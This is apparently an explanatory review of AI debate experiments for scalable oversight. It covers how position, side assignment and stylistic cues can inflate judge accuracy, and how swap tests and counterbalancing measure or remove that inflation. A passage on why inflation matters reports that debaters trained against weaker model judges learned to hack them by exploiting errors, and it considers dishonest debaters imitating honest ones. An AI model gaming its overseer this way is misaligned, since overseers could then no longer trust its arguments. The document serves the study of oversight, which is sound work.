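# Position, assignment and stylistic cues that reveal the truthful side in AI debate experiments

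## What debate experiments measure, and how a cue can stand in for the argument

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know or can do more than the people who check their work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an approach to this problem. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, human or machine, decides between them. The hope is that the honest side tends to win, because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

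Researchers have since run many such debates, with people or language models as the speakers. Their headline result is usually the judge's accuracy, the percentage of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. This accuracy is evidence for debate only if the judge chose by weighing the arguments. A judge might instead pick the correct answer because it usually comes first in the list, or because speakers who defend false answers write in a recognisable manner or take longer to reply. Each of these features is a *cue*, meaning anything in the transcript or the procedure, apart from the content of the arguments, that a judge could use to choose an answer.

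### Hiding the story from the judge

A debate experiment needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone, but the experimenter must know the answers to score the judge. The common solution is to give the speakers a text and withhold it from the judge.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) developed the experimental setup that much later research follows. They took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They used only questions about science-fiction short stories, which averaged about 27,700 characters, and only hard ones, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers with unlimited time got right. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that QuALITY's annotators had most often picked as the best distractor. General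 knowledge helps little with questions about invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

In each session, the experimenters randomly assign one answer to each of two debaters who have read the story. The judge, who has not read the story, states a probability for each answer. The debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns. In every round, the judge comments, asks questions and revises the probabilities. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation. The software highlights the quotations, so the judge knows that those words appear in the story, but anything else in the speech could be false. The judge decides when to stop and incurs a small penalty for each extra round. In an average human debate, the quotations revealed about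 3.5% of the story.

In *debate*, the speaker who argues for the answer marked correct is the correct side, and the opponent is the false side. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single speaker, the consultant, who argues for an answer that is false half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

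Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden story but used language models as the speakers. They set three rounds and a 900-word transcript limit under either protocol, so that debate could not do better merely by giving the judge more to read. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, since a speaker with a false answer could then invent a story to fit it.

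They also measured two reference points. A *naive judge* sees the question and the two answers and nothing else. A judge with full access, whom Khan and colleagues call the expert judge, reads the whole story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the same two baselines under the names "QA without article" and "QA with article". Between them lies the gap that a protocol is there to close, and the share it closes is

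(accuracy under the protocol − naive accuracy) ÷ (full-access accuracy − naive accuracy).

For debate with model judges, Khan and colleagues put this share at about 60%.

### The headline results

| Judges and speakers | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges, human speakers (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Human judges, GPT-4 speakers (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
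| Model judges, GPT-4-Turbo speakers (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human judges, GPT-4-Turbo speakers (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (expected) |

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, which was the first sign that debate helps on a realistic task. The result rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference is only narrowly significant (p = 0.04). Khan and colleagues then found a much wider gap with model judges, who were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. Human judges reading the same kind of transcript did better still.

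In the GPT-4 row, there was no significant difference between the protocols, and judges did slightly better with a GPT-4 consultant than with a skilled human one. It would be strange if a weaker expert made for better oversight. Michael and colleagues attribute the result at least partly to GPT-4 being bad at arguing for false answers, which judges could tell. If so, some of the judges' 80% accuracy depended on this weakness and would disappear with a more skilled liar.

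These figures also come from one kind of task, in which the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues object that this handicap is artificial, because future AI systems will probably surpass their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge, not just access to documents. Across nine tasks, they found that debate beat the naive judge on those with a hidden text (except with the weakest judge model) and gave mixed results on the others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole problem, either a programming task or a logic puzzle, and debate improved on consultancy in three of five model pairings. Based on the earlier literature, they suggest that some of the gain with hidden passages may come from giving the judge evidence rather than from better checking.

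Studies with human judges and no hidden story have also favoured debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while accuracy under consultancy fell by 1.3%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. Results for weaker model judges were mixed.

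Experimenters still like to hide the story from the judge because the judge must then depend on the debaters. This dependence is a weakness when the transcript contains cues to the truthful side, because a judge with nothing else to go on has every reason to use them.

### Two conditions for an inflated accuracy

A cue can inflate accuracy only if it correlates with the correct answer across the experiment's items and the judge uses it. A cue that correlates with the correct answer is a *leak*, because a judge who relies on it will score above chance.

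A little arithmetic shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose the judge goes by the cue on a share *u* of the items. On those items the cue gives the right answer with probability *c*, and the arguments alone would have led the judge to the right answer with probability *a*. Using the cue then changes accuracy by

*u* × (*c* − *a*).

In an invented example, a judge decides 100 items. The judge finds the arguments convincing on 50 of them and gets 45 of those right. On the other 50 the judge is undecided and tosses a coin, which gives another 25 correct answers, so accuracy is 70%. If the judge instead follows a cue that is right 80% of the time, 40 of the undecided items come out correct, and accuracy rises to 85% even though the speakers have argued no better. Here *u* is 0.5, *c* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, which gives the 15-point gain.

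If the cue is uncorrelated with the truth, *c* is 0.5, and using it on undecided items gives the same expected accuracy as flipping the coin. Accuracy falls if the judge also lets the cue override arguments that would have been convincing. If that happens on ten items, of which the judge would otherwise have got nine right, the expected number correct drops to five, and overall accuracy falls from 70% to 66%.

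A leak that the judge ignores has no effect, because *u* is zero. But a different judge, or the same judge after practice with feedback, may notice it.

The table shows the four cases, with invented examples of three kinds of cue. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer or speaker because of where it appears in the prompt or transcript. *Side assignment* is the rule that decides which speaker argues for the correct answer and which for the false one. The style example is a *tell*, a feature of style or behaviour that is more common in arguments for false answers than in arguments for correct ones, or the reverse.

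| | Correlated with the correct answer, and used | Correlated, but not used | Used, but not correlated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on accuracy** | Can inflate it | None yet | Adds error | None |
| **Position** | Correct answer always first; judge favours the first answer | Correct answer always first; judge indifferent to order | Random order; judge favours the first answer | Random order; judge indifferent to order |
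| **Side assignment** | Consultant correct on 80% of items; judge inclined to trust consultants | Consultant correct on 80% of items; judge starts every item at even odds | Consultant correct on 50% of items; judge inclined to trust consultants | Consultant correct on 50% of items; judge starts every item at even odds |
| **Style** | False side hedges more; judge distrusts hedging | False side hedges more; judge pays no attention to hedging | Both sides hedge equally often; judge distrusts hedging | Both sides hedge equally often; judge pays no attention to hedging |

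The two conditions are necessary for a leak to inflate accuracy but not quite sufficient, which is why even the left-hand column is worded with "can". A leak that is right 60% of the time will lower accuracy if the judge follows it on items where the arguments would have led to the right answer more than 60% of the time.

The position row has a published example. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges favoured certain positions, so they had every debate judged in both orders and warned that accuracy "might be artificially inflated" otherwise. According to a footnote in Kenton and colleagues, when Khan and colleagues used a single order, the correct answer always came first. Kenton and colleagues' own judges often had a position bias too, but the correct answer was equally likely to be in either place. Moving from one random order to both orders made no significant difference to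 their mean accuracy, as one would expect, since position carried no information about the truth in either arrangement. The bias may still have lowered accuracy in both.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters spoke one after the other. An experimenter can keep this preference from inflating average accuracy by having the correct side speak second exactly half the time, so that position doesn't correlate with correctness. The models were also more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. Changing the speaking order doesn't remove this advantage, which mostly helps the correct side wherever a model's beliefs are mostly right. The study's questions were subjective, so it has no accuracy figure that the advantage could inflate. Such an advantage is a leak if it comes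 from a cue such as a more confident tone, but not if it comes from better evidence for the true answer, which debate is supposed to bring out.

Showing that judges use a cue is harder than showing that the cue exists. Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which human judges had gone wrong and concluded that in 13% of the mistaken debates (about three sessions), the judge had decided on superficial behaviour. Because they tagged only mistakes, their count leaves out judges who decided on superficial behaviour and happened to be right, which are the cases that inflate accuracy.

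The naive baseline offers limited protection against such cues. It can expose questions that judges can guess from the wording of the answers. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60% with no transcript, which may be a case of this, although their 480 judgements covered only 24 questions and a few easy ones would be enough to produce that score. The naive judge never reads the speeches, so it cannot pick up a cue inside them. Such a cue raises accuracy under the protocol but leaves naive accuracy unchanged, so its effect is counted as a larger share of the gap closed.

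### Why inflation matters

Debate experiments use questions with known answers, such as questions about a short story, to predict how well a judge would do when the answer is unknown and the speakers are more capable than the judge. Some cues cannot exist in that setting, because if no one knows the correct answer, no one can always list it first or give it to the consultant 80% of the time. The judge will therefore lose any accuracy that came from those cues.

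Stylistic cues are harder to deal with because they depend on the debater. The models in these experiments had been trained with rewards for honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models. Michael and colleagues caution against artificially weakening the dishonest debater, for instance by using only models trained to be helpful and honest, since successful dishonest strategies might then appear only once systems are much more capable. Training debaters to win could also make stylistic cues less reliable. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which debaters trained against a weaker model judge learned to "hack" it by exploiting its errors. A cue that judges rely on would be an obvious target. Once the dishonest debater can imitate an honest one, *c* may fall below one half, and the judge would do better to guess at random than to trust the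 cue.

Concession is the most extreme cue of this kind. Some models, when told to defend a false answer, give up partway through. Khan and colleagues point out that if this happened every time, the judge would score 100%, but the protocol would still be useless whenever the model did not know the right answer.

Leaks can distort comparisons between protocols as well as the absolute figures, because a leak need not affect debate and consultancy equally. If clumsy lying gives away a lone consultant more readily than a debater, it raises the consultancy figure and hides a real advantage of debate. This is one possible explanation for the 78% and 80% with GPT-4 speakers. A leak that is stronger in debate would make debate look better even if it had no real advantage.

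## Measuring whether a judge favours an answer's position

The *swap test* shows whether a judge favours a position. The experimenter has the judge decide the same debates twice, with the order of answers and speakers reversed the second time, and compares the verdicts. Putting the correct answer first in a random half of the debates keeps position from inflating accuracy, but it does not show whether the judge has such a preference.

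### How to run a swap test

For a model judge, the procedure has five steps.

1. Finish all the debates and save the transcripts, so that the judge reads the same words in both orders.
2. Have the judge decide each debate once with the correct side first and once with the correct side second. Start each judgment in a fresh context, with the same instructions and settings.
3. Translate each verdict from a place ("the first answer", "answer A") into the answer that stood there.
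4. Sort the debates into four groups: right in both orders, wrong in both, right only when the correct side is first, and right only when it is second.
5. Have the judge decide each debate again in each order, with nothing changed, to see how often the verdict changes by chance.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the label "A" refers to a different answer after the swap. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a statistical method for combining the verdicts of human and model raters, counts a vote for "Assistant A" in the reversed prompt as a vote for the original response B. If the experimenter forgets to translate the labels in this way, a judge who always picks the first answer will look perfectly consistent, and a judge who sticks to one answer will seem to switch every time.

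A debate also has two orders to reverse, the order of the answers in the prompt and the order of the speeches in the transcript. Reversing both together measures their combined effect. Reversing the speeches is straightforward only if the speakers wrote them without seeing each other's. If the second speaker was replying to the first, the transcript stops making sense when the speeches are swapped. The experimenter can then reverse only the answers, or rerun the debate with the other side starting. But the arguments will also differ in a new debate, and they may be the reason for a different verdict.

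### An example with 200 debates

Suppose a judge has decided 200 debates in both orders, with these results.

| | Right when the correct side is second | Wrong when the correct side is second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when the correct side is first** | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| **Wrong when the correct side is first** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The judge's accuracy is 80% when the correct answer comes first and 65% when it comes second, an average of 72.5%. An experimenter who always listed the correct answer first would have reported 80%.

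The *flip rate* is the share of debates in which the chosen answer changes when the order is reversed. Here it is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The judge chose the first answer both times in 40 of those 50 debates and the second answer both times in the other 10. The *signed preference* is the difference between these two counts as a share of all debates, which is here (40 − 10) ÷ 200, or 15 percentage points in favour of the first position. It always equals the gap between the two accuracies, here 80% minus 65%.

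An exact paired test (McNemar's test) checks whether chance could explain the preference. It leaves out the 150 debates with a stable verdict. If the judge had no preference for either place, each of the 50 flips would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would then occur about twice in 100,000 experiments (p ≈ 0.00002). The 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from about 8 to 22 points.

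Pooling all 400 verdicts makes the evidence of a position preference look much weaker. The judge chose the first answer in 230 of them (57.5%), and testing that share against one half gives p ≈ 0.003. Each of the 150 stable debates adds one first-place choice and one second-place choice whatever the judge's preference, which pulls the share towards one half.

A judge can have a high flip rate without favouring either position. If the 50 flips had split evenly, accuracy would have been 72.5% in both orders and the paired test would have shown no difference, even though a quarter of the judge's answers changed between the two readings.

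### Separating order from chance

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some of those 50 flips might have happened without any change of order. The repeats in step 5 measure this *random inconsistency*, the share of debates where two runs in the same order disagree.

A short calculation shows how to compare it with the flip rate. Suppose that on some debate the judge picks the correct answer with probability *p* when it comes first and *q* when it comes second. Two runs in opposite orders disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), depending on the order. Subtracting the average of these last two from the opposite-order figure leaves (*p* − *q*)². Over a whole experiment, then, apart from sampling error,

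flip rate − random inconsistency = average of (*p* − *q*)²

signed preference = average of (*p* − *q*).

Effects in opposite directions cancel in the signed preference, but they can't cancel once squared. This is why an experimenter needs all three quantities.

If the repeats in the example show a random inconsistency of 8%, the flip rate exceeds it by 17 points. Had order shifted every debate by the same 15 points, the excess would have been only 0.15², or about 2 points. The larger excess means that the effect of order varies a great deal between debates. It may be large in some and absent in others, or favour first place in some and second place in others.

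Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed three metrics for these quantities. *Repetition stability* measures whether a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. *Position consistency* measures whether the same answer wins after the swap. For a judge who must pick one of two answers, it is one minus the flip rate, or 75% in the example. *Preference fairness* measures whether the remaining verdicts favour one position. They applied the metrics to 15 model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations and concluded that chance does not explain position bias.

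In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), "flip rate" means the share of verdicts that differ from the most common verdict on the same pair, not the share that change when the responses are swapped. The paper reports an average flip rate of 13.6% for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. Two runs disagree more often than this. If 14% of the verdicts on a pair are in the minority, two runs disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, so the figure mixes chance with any effect of order.

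The same study's results on position bias are sometimes hard to interpret because "A" stands for a particular response in one part of the paper and for whichever response came first in another. The majority of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts went to "response A" on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%, p = 0.024), and GPT-4.1-mini's on 17 (59%, not significant). Yagubyan takes this as a first-place preference in GPT-4o-mini. If "A" was a particular response, though, the judge may have rated those responses higher on their merits. If "A" was the first position, a judge that always preferred the same response would have split its votes about evenly between A and B, because the order was random. A flip rate of zero, which each judge had on at least eight pairs, would then mean that it had picked the same position all 50 times. With random order, the flip rate and the count of A majorities cannot measure consistency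 and position bias at once. Recording both the order and the chosen response for every run avoids the problem.

Repeated voting reduces chance variation in a judge's verdicts, but it does not remove position bias and can magnify it if the answers stay in the same order. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. But if a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time when it is first and 40% when it is second, a majority of 11 votes will be right about 75% of the time when the correct answer is first and 25% when it is second. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to about 50.

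### Measured sizes in model judges

In an appendix on position bias, Khan and colleagues describe model judges that changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed, yet were still more than 98% confident. A judge's stated confidence therefore doesn't show that it would reach the same verdict if the answers were swapped.

Zhang and colleagues model a judge's choice using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing answer A to the probability of choosing answer B. In their model, the log-odds are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B comes first, where θ is the judge's preference for answer A and β is its preference for first place. Adding the two log-odds and dividing by four gives θ, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by four gives β. Testing only one order gives either θ + β or θ − β, which isn't enough to separate the judge's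 preference for an answer from its preference for a position.

If a judge gives the first answer 98% in both orders, the log-odds for A are about 3.9 when A is first and −3.9 when it is second. These add up to zero, so θ is zero and the judge has shown no preference between the answers, despite its confidence. If a judge instead gives the correct answer 90% when it is first and 60% when it is second, θ is about 0.65 and β about 0.45. The model implies that without position bias this judge would give the correct answer 79%.

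In a simulation, the method recovered the bias of an invented judge with β = 1.40. If it could not declare a tie, this judge would choose the first of two equally good answers about 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found systematic order effects in real models' verdicts on summaries. However, their statistical model gives each judge a single β for all items. If a judge favours first place on some items and second place on others, β can be close to zero even though order decides many verdicts.

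The legal experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) suggests that this can happen. It used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Language models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) decided who should win. For the swap test, the researchers reversed the order of both the parties and the arguments, using only trials between their strongest and weakest advocates, since order should matter least when one side argues much better. The flip rate and the preference for a place can be measured in these cases, but accuracy can't, because the cases have no agreed correct answer.

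Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Five of the set-ups show that this flip rate is a poor measure of which position a judge favours.

| Judge | Winner changed with the order | Chose the party presented first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% |
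| DeepSeek Reasoner 3.1 | 24% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% |

Mistral Small clearly favoured second place. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict far more often but had almost no net preference. A judge tossing a coin would change its verdict in 50% of trials and choose each place equally often, so GPT-5-nano's results are close to guessing. Suttle and Lillis suspect the same from other tests. When they showed this model only an argument against its earlier decision, it switched sides in 82% of trials.

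Eight of the 20 set-ups showed a significant preference for a position, three for the first and five for the second. This is probably an undercount, because the analysis pooled the verdicts from both orders instead of using the paired test. The reported percentages fit 116 trials per judge, so the counts can be recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, changed its verdict in 21 trials when the order was swapped. It chose the second party both times in 18 trials and the first party both times in three. The pooled test gives p = 0.057, and the paired test gives p ≈ 0.001. At least three more set-ups pass the usual 5% threshold under the paired test but not the pooled one. But all 116 trials come from the same 15 cases, so either test may overstate the certainty.

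To compare the reversals with random inconsistency, Suttle and Lillis also asked each judge to decide the cases several times without any arguments and recorded how often it gave its most common verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger budget did so 92% of the time. Two runs of a judge this consistent would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, depending on whether its uncertainty is concentrated in a few cases or spread over all of them. Its 11% reversal rate falls within that range, so it may be due to chance alone. The equivalent range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 3% to 6%, well below its 18% reversal rate. Repeating the full prompt in the same order would have given a better baseline, because adding arguments may make a judge more or less consistent.

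Shi and colleagues found that position bias varied between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on the length of the material. In debate experiments, a swap test on easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to position bias on hard ones.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied whether model judges prefer answers that display citations. When only one of two answers showed source titles and citation markers, verdicts depended partly on the order of the answers. GPT-5.5's rate of choosing the cited answer differed by 2.7 percentage points between orders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash had larger gaps. To check for a general position bias, the researchers gave Claude and DeepSeek two identical answers without citations, in 1,600 comparisons altogether. Both judges declared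 a tie every time, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order effect depends on the citations.

The tie result is weak evidence that a judge has no position bias in general, because the judge only has to notice that the two texts are the same. Debate judges read two different cases and usually have to pick one. A judge who finds them equally good may let position break the tie, and the forced choice hides this. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices are compatible with any share of hidden ties. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict can reveal some hidden ties, but not when the judge is 98% confident in both orders.

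Experimenters can't reuse the figures from these studies, because the direction of the preference differs between models, and even between settings of the same model, and the effect depends on the material. The swap test therefore has to use the debate experiment's own judge, prompt and transcripts.

### Human judges

People remember a debate they have already judged, so the same person can't give independent verdicts on both orders. The experimenter can instead show each debate in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others, then compare the two groups' accuracy on each debate. This comparison shows which position people favour as a group and by how much, but not how often any one person's verdict would change if the order were reversed.

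The published results for human judges seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues found only a small effect of order, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report a large one in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people each read one debate, written by language models, about a detective story. One side accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < 0.001). The experiment was mainly about rhetorical manipulation, but the gap was wider in the 72 judgments of debates without manipulation, at 75% against 32%.

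Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never reversed the speaking order within a story. The correct side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two. They describe this as balanced, and across the whole experiment the correct side did speak first in about half of the judgments. But comparing 63% with 41% also compares one pair of stories with the other. If the culprit was easier to identify in the first pair, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

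Accuracy varied widely between stories. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 66% about *The Diamond Necklace*, 51% about *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and 29% about *The Missing Briefcase*. The correct side appears to have spoken first in the two stories with the highest accuracy. In the questionnaire for the quarterback story, the second side accuses Eddie, who is innocent. One participant's comment on the necklace story describes the second side as accusing the colonel, who is also innocent.

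This does not show that the stories caused the gap, since accuracy in those two stories may have been high because the correct side spoke first. Each story appeared in only one order, so the data fit a strong order effect, a difference in difficulty, or some of both. An independent measure of difficulty would help separate these explanations. One possible measure is the votes that readers of the original mysteries cast on who was guilty, which Liu and colleagues used to select the innocent suspects.

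The small p-value does not establish that order had an effect either. It is calculated as if the 369 judgments were independent evidence about order, but order varied only between four stories. If two of the four were chosen at random to have the correct side first, there would be six possible pairs, so the two easiest stories would be chosen one time in six even if order had no effect. Having more participants read the same debates would give a more precise estimate of accuracy for each story, but would not separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

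The same problem affects another of their results. Participants sided with the manipulated speaker 67% of the time when that speaker went first and 50% of the time when that speaker went second. Both sides were manipulated in every story, but the first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect, so a first-speaker advantage can't be distinguished from a tendency to find those four suspects more guilty.

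So the study does not establish that having the correct side speak first raises human accuracy by 22 points, and it does not contradict the small effect that Khan and colleagues found. A large order effect in people remains possible, and an experiment could test for it by showing every story in both orders. Order did not inflate the study's overall accuracy of about 52%, since the correct side spoke first in slightly under half of the judgments.

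## Balancing the order of answers and speeches

How much a position preference distorts accuracy depends on how unevenly the experimenter has placed the correct side. Suppose the correct side comes first in a share *q* of the debates, and the judge is right with probability *a*₁ when it comes first and *a*₂ when it comes second. The expected accuracy is

*q* × *a*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *a*₂.

If the correct side comes first in 80% of debates, the judge in the 200-debate example will score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 65% = 77%, instead of the 72.5% that equal shares would give. Subtracting the balanced figure from the formula leaves the inflation:

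(*q* − ½) × (*a*₁ − *a*₂).

The second factor is the signed preference from the swap test, so the inflation cannot exceed half that preference, or 7.5 points here. If the judge favours second place, the factor is negative, and putting the correct side first lowers accuracy. For a judge who always picks the first answer, *a*₁ is 1 and *a*₂ is 0, so accuracy equals *q* whatever the speakers argue.

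The formula assumes that order is unrelated to difficulty. If the correct side comes first in the easier questions, as may have happened with Liu and colleagues' detective stories, *a*₁ and *a*₂ describe different questions, and setting *q* to one half does not help. The experimenter should therefore balance the order within each story or dataset as well as overall.

### Ways of balancing

The simplest method is to randomize the order of each debate. With 200 debates, the share with the correct side first will typically differ from one half by about 3.5 percentage points, which shifts accuracy by only 0.5 points in the example. The usual standard error accounts for this variation. But if the experimenter reuses one random order for several judges, they will all have the same chance imbalance, and averaging over judges with similar preferences won't remove it.

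*Counterbalancing* puts the correct side first in exactly half of the debates. It needs no extra judgments, and it matters most in small experiments. If the order is chosen at random for each of 24 questions, there is about a 15% chance that the correct side will be in the same position at least 16 times. The experimenter should randomize which debates put the correct side first, because a human judge who receives feedback could notice a strict alternation.

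Judging every debate in both orders requires twice as many verdicts. Each debate then scores 1 if the judge is right both times, ½ if right once and 0 if wrong both times. The average in the example is still 72.5%, but its standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.6 points, about what 290 debates with one verdict each would give. The second verdict adds relatively little work when the speeches take a lot of compute to generate. Khan and colleagues, for example, generated 16 candidates for each speech in their main comparison, or 96 for a three-round debate. The standard error has to be calculated from the 200 debate scores, because treating the 400 verdicts as independent makes it too small, at 2.2 points.

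All three methods remove the leak, but none corrects the judge's errors. The judge changed its verdict with the order in 50 of the 200 debates, and averaging counts 25 of those as correct, the same as guessing. If it had decided all 50 on the arguments, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 60% to 85%. The balanced figure is therefore the accuracy of a biased judge. If order sways the judge more in debate than in consultancy, debate will look worse than it would with an unbiased judge.

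### Scoring the disagreements

Some experimenters keep a verdict only if the judge reaches it in both orders. How they handle debates where the verdict changes with the order can affect the result more than the position bias did.

| Method | The example judge | A judge who tosses a coin | A judge who always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side always first | 80% | 50% | 100% |
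| Random or counterbalanced order | 72.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both orders, disagreement scores ½ | 72.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both orders, disagreement counts as wrong | 60% | 25% | 0% |
| Both orders, disagreements left out | 80% of 150 debates | 50% of half the debates | no debates left |

If disagreements count as wrong, guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, so the naive judge needs the same scoring rule for a fair comparison. Excluding disagreements brings the figure back to 80%, this time because the hardest debates have been removed. It also makes protocols harder to compare, since the judge may be undecided about different questions in debate and in consultancy.

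*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (Soumik, 2026; not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title) compared nine debiasing strategies on five judge models from 2024 and 2025. Its results show how much the scoring rule matters. The swap strategy declared a tie whenever the judge's verdicts in the two orders differed. One of the benchmarks, LLMBar, consists of adversarial pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

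| Judge, accuracy on LLMBar | One order | Both orders, disagreement is a tie | One order, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Swapping lowered accuracy for all five judges, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Soumik concludes that experimenters should avoid swapping on such material. But the losses follow from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a better response, so a tie is always wrong, and a judge gets credit only for being right in both orders. Its score therefore can't exceed its accuracy in either order alone, apart from random variation between runs. If a judge got half credit when its two verdicts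 disagreed, one that is equally accurate in both orders would have lost nothing.

The same rule helped slightly on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preference labels. People had called 24% of the 400 sampled pairs a tie, so extra ties were sometimes right. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17 ties to 51, and its agreement with people rose from 63.5% to 68.2%. As with LLMBar, a tie is never right on a debate question with one correct answer, so scoring disagreements as wrong will reduce accuracy there too.

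Soumik's strongest strategy on MT-Bench combined the swap with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, although on LLMBar it reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik argues that a better prompt makes the judge more consistent, so fewer disagreements turn into ties. The published counts support this only for Claude, whose ties fell from 33% with the plain swap to 12% with the combination. Ties rose slightly for the two Gemini models and Llama. Better prompting can make a judge more accurate, but it does not replace balancing, because any remaining preference still inflates accuracy when *q* differs from one half.

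If the judge gives probabilities, the experimenter can also settle disagreements between the two orders by averaging each answer's probabilities and choosing the answer with the higher average. For example, if the judge gives the correct answer 90% when it is first and 40% when it is second, the average is 65% and the correct answer is chosen. This measures the accuracy of a judge with two readings, so the experimenter should compare it only with baselines that also had two.

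The averaged probability differs from what an unbiased judge would give, because averaging probabilities does not undo a shift in the log-odds. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point this out in their paper on *DIAL*, a method for combining the verdicts of model judges and people. The earlier judge gave the correct answer 90% in one order and 60% in the other, which averages to 75%, but removing the order effect gives 79%. If the shift is equally large in both directions, both calculations favor the same answer. The difference matters when the experimenter wants to know whether the judge's confidence is justified.

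### What has to move in a swap

A swap should change the order and nothing else that the judge could notice. In a typical debate prompt, these parts have to move together:

- the list of answers and their labels
- speaker names that express a place, such as "Debater A"
- the two speeches in every round
- the sentence that tells the judge who argues for which answer
- references to "Debater A" or "answer B" inside the speeches and in the judge's own questions
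- the instruction on how to give the verdict, if it lists the answers

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the judge's prompt lists the two positions, names the debater defending each, and repeats both positions in the instruction for the final answer. The judge has to write out its chosen position instead of a letter, so the experimenter doesn't need to translate the verdict after swapping the positions.

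Reversing only the order of the speeches can make a biased judge look fair. If each speaker keeps the name "Debater A" or "Debater B", a judge who favours "Debater A" will choose the same speaker both times and appear consistent. If the correct side is always called "Debater A", the name also reveals which side is correct.

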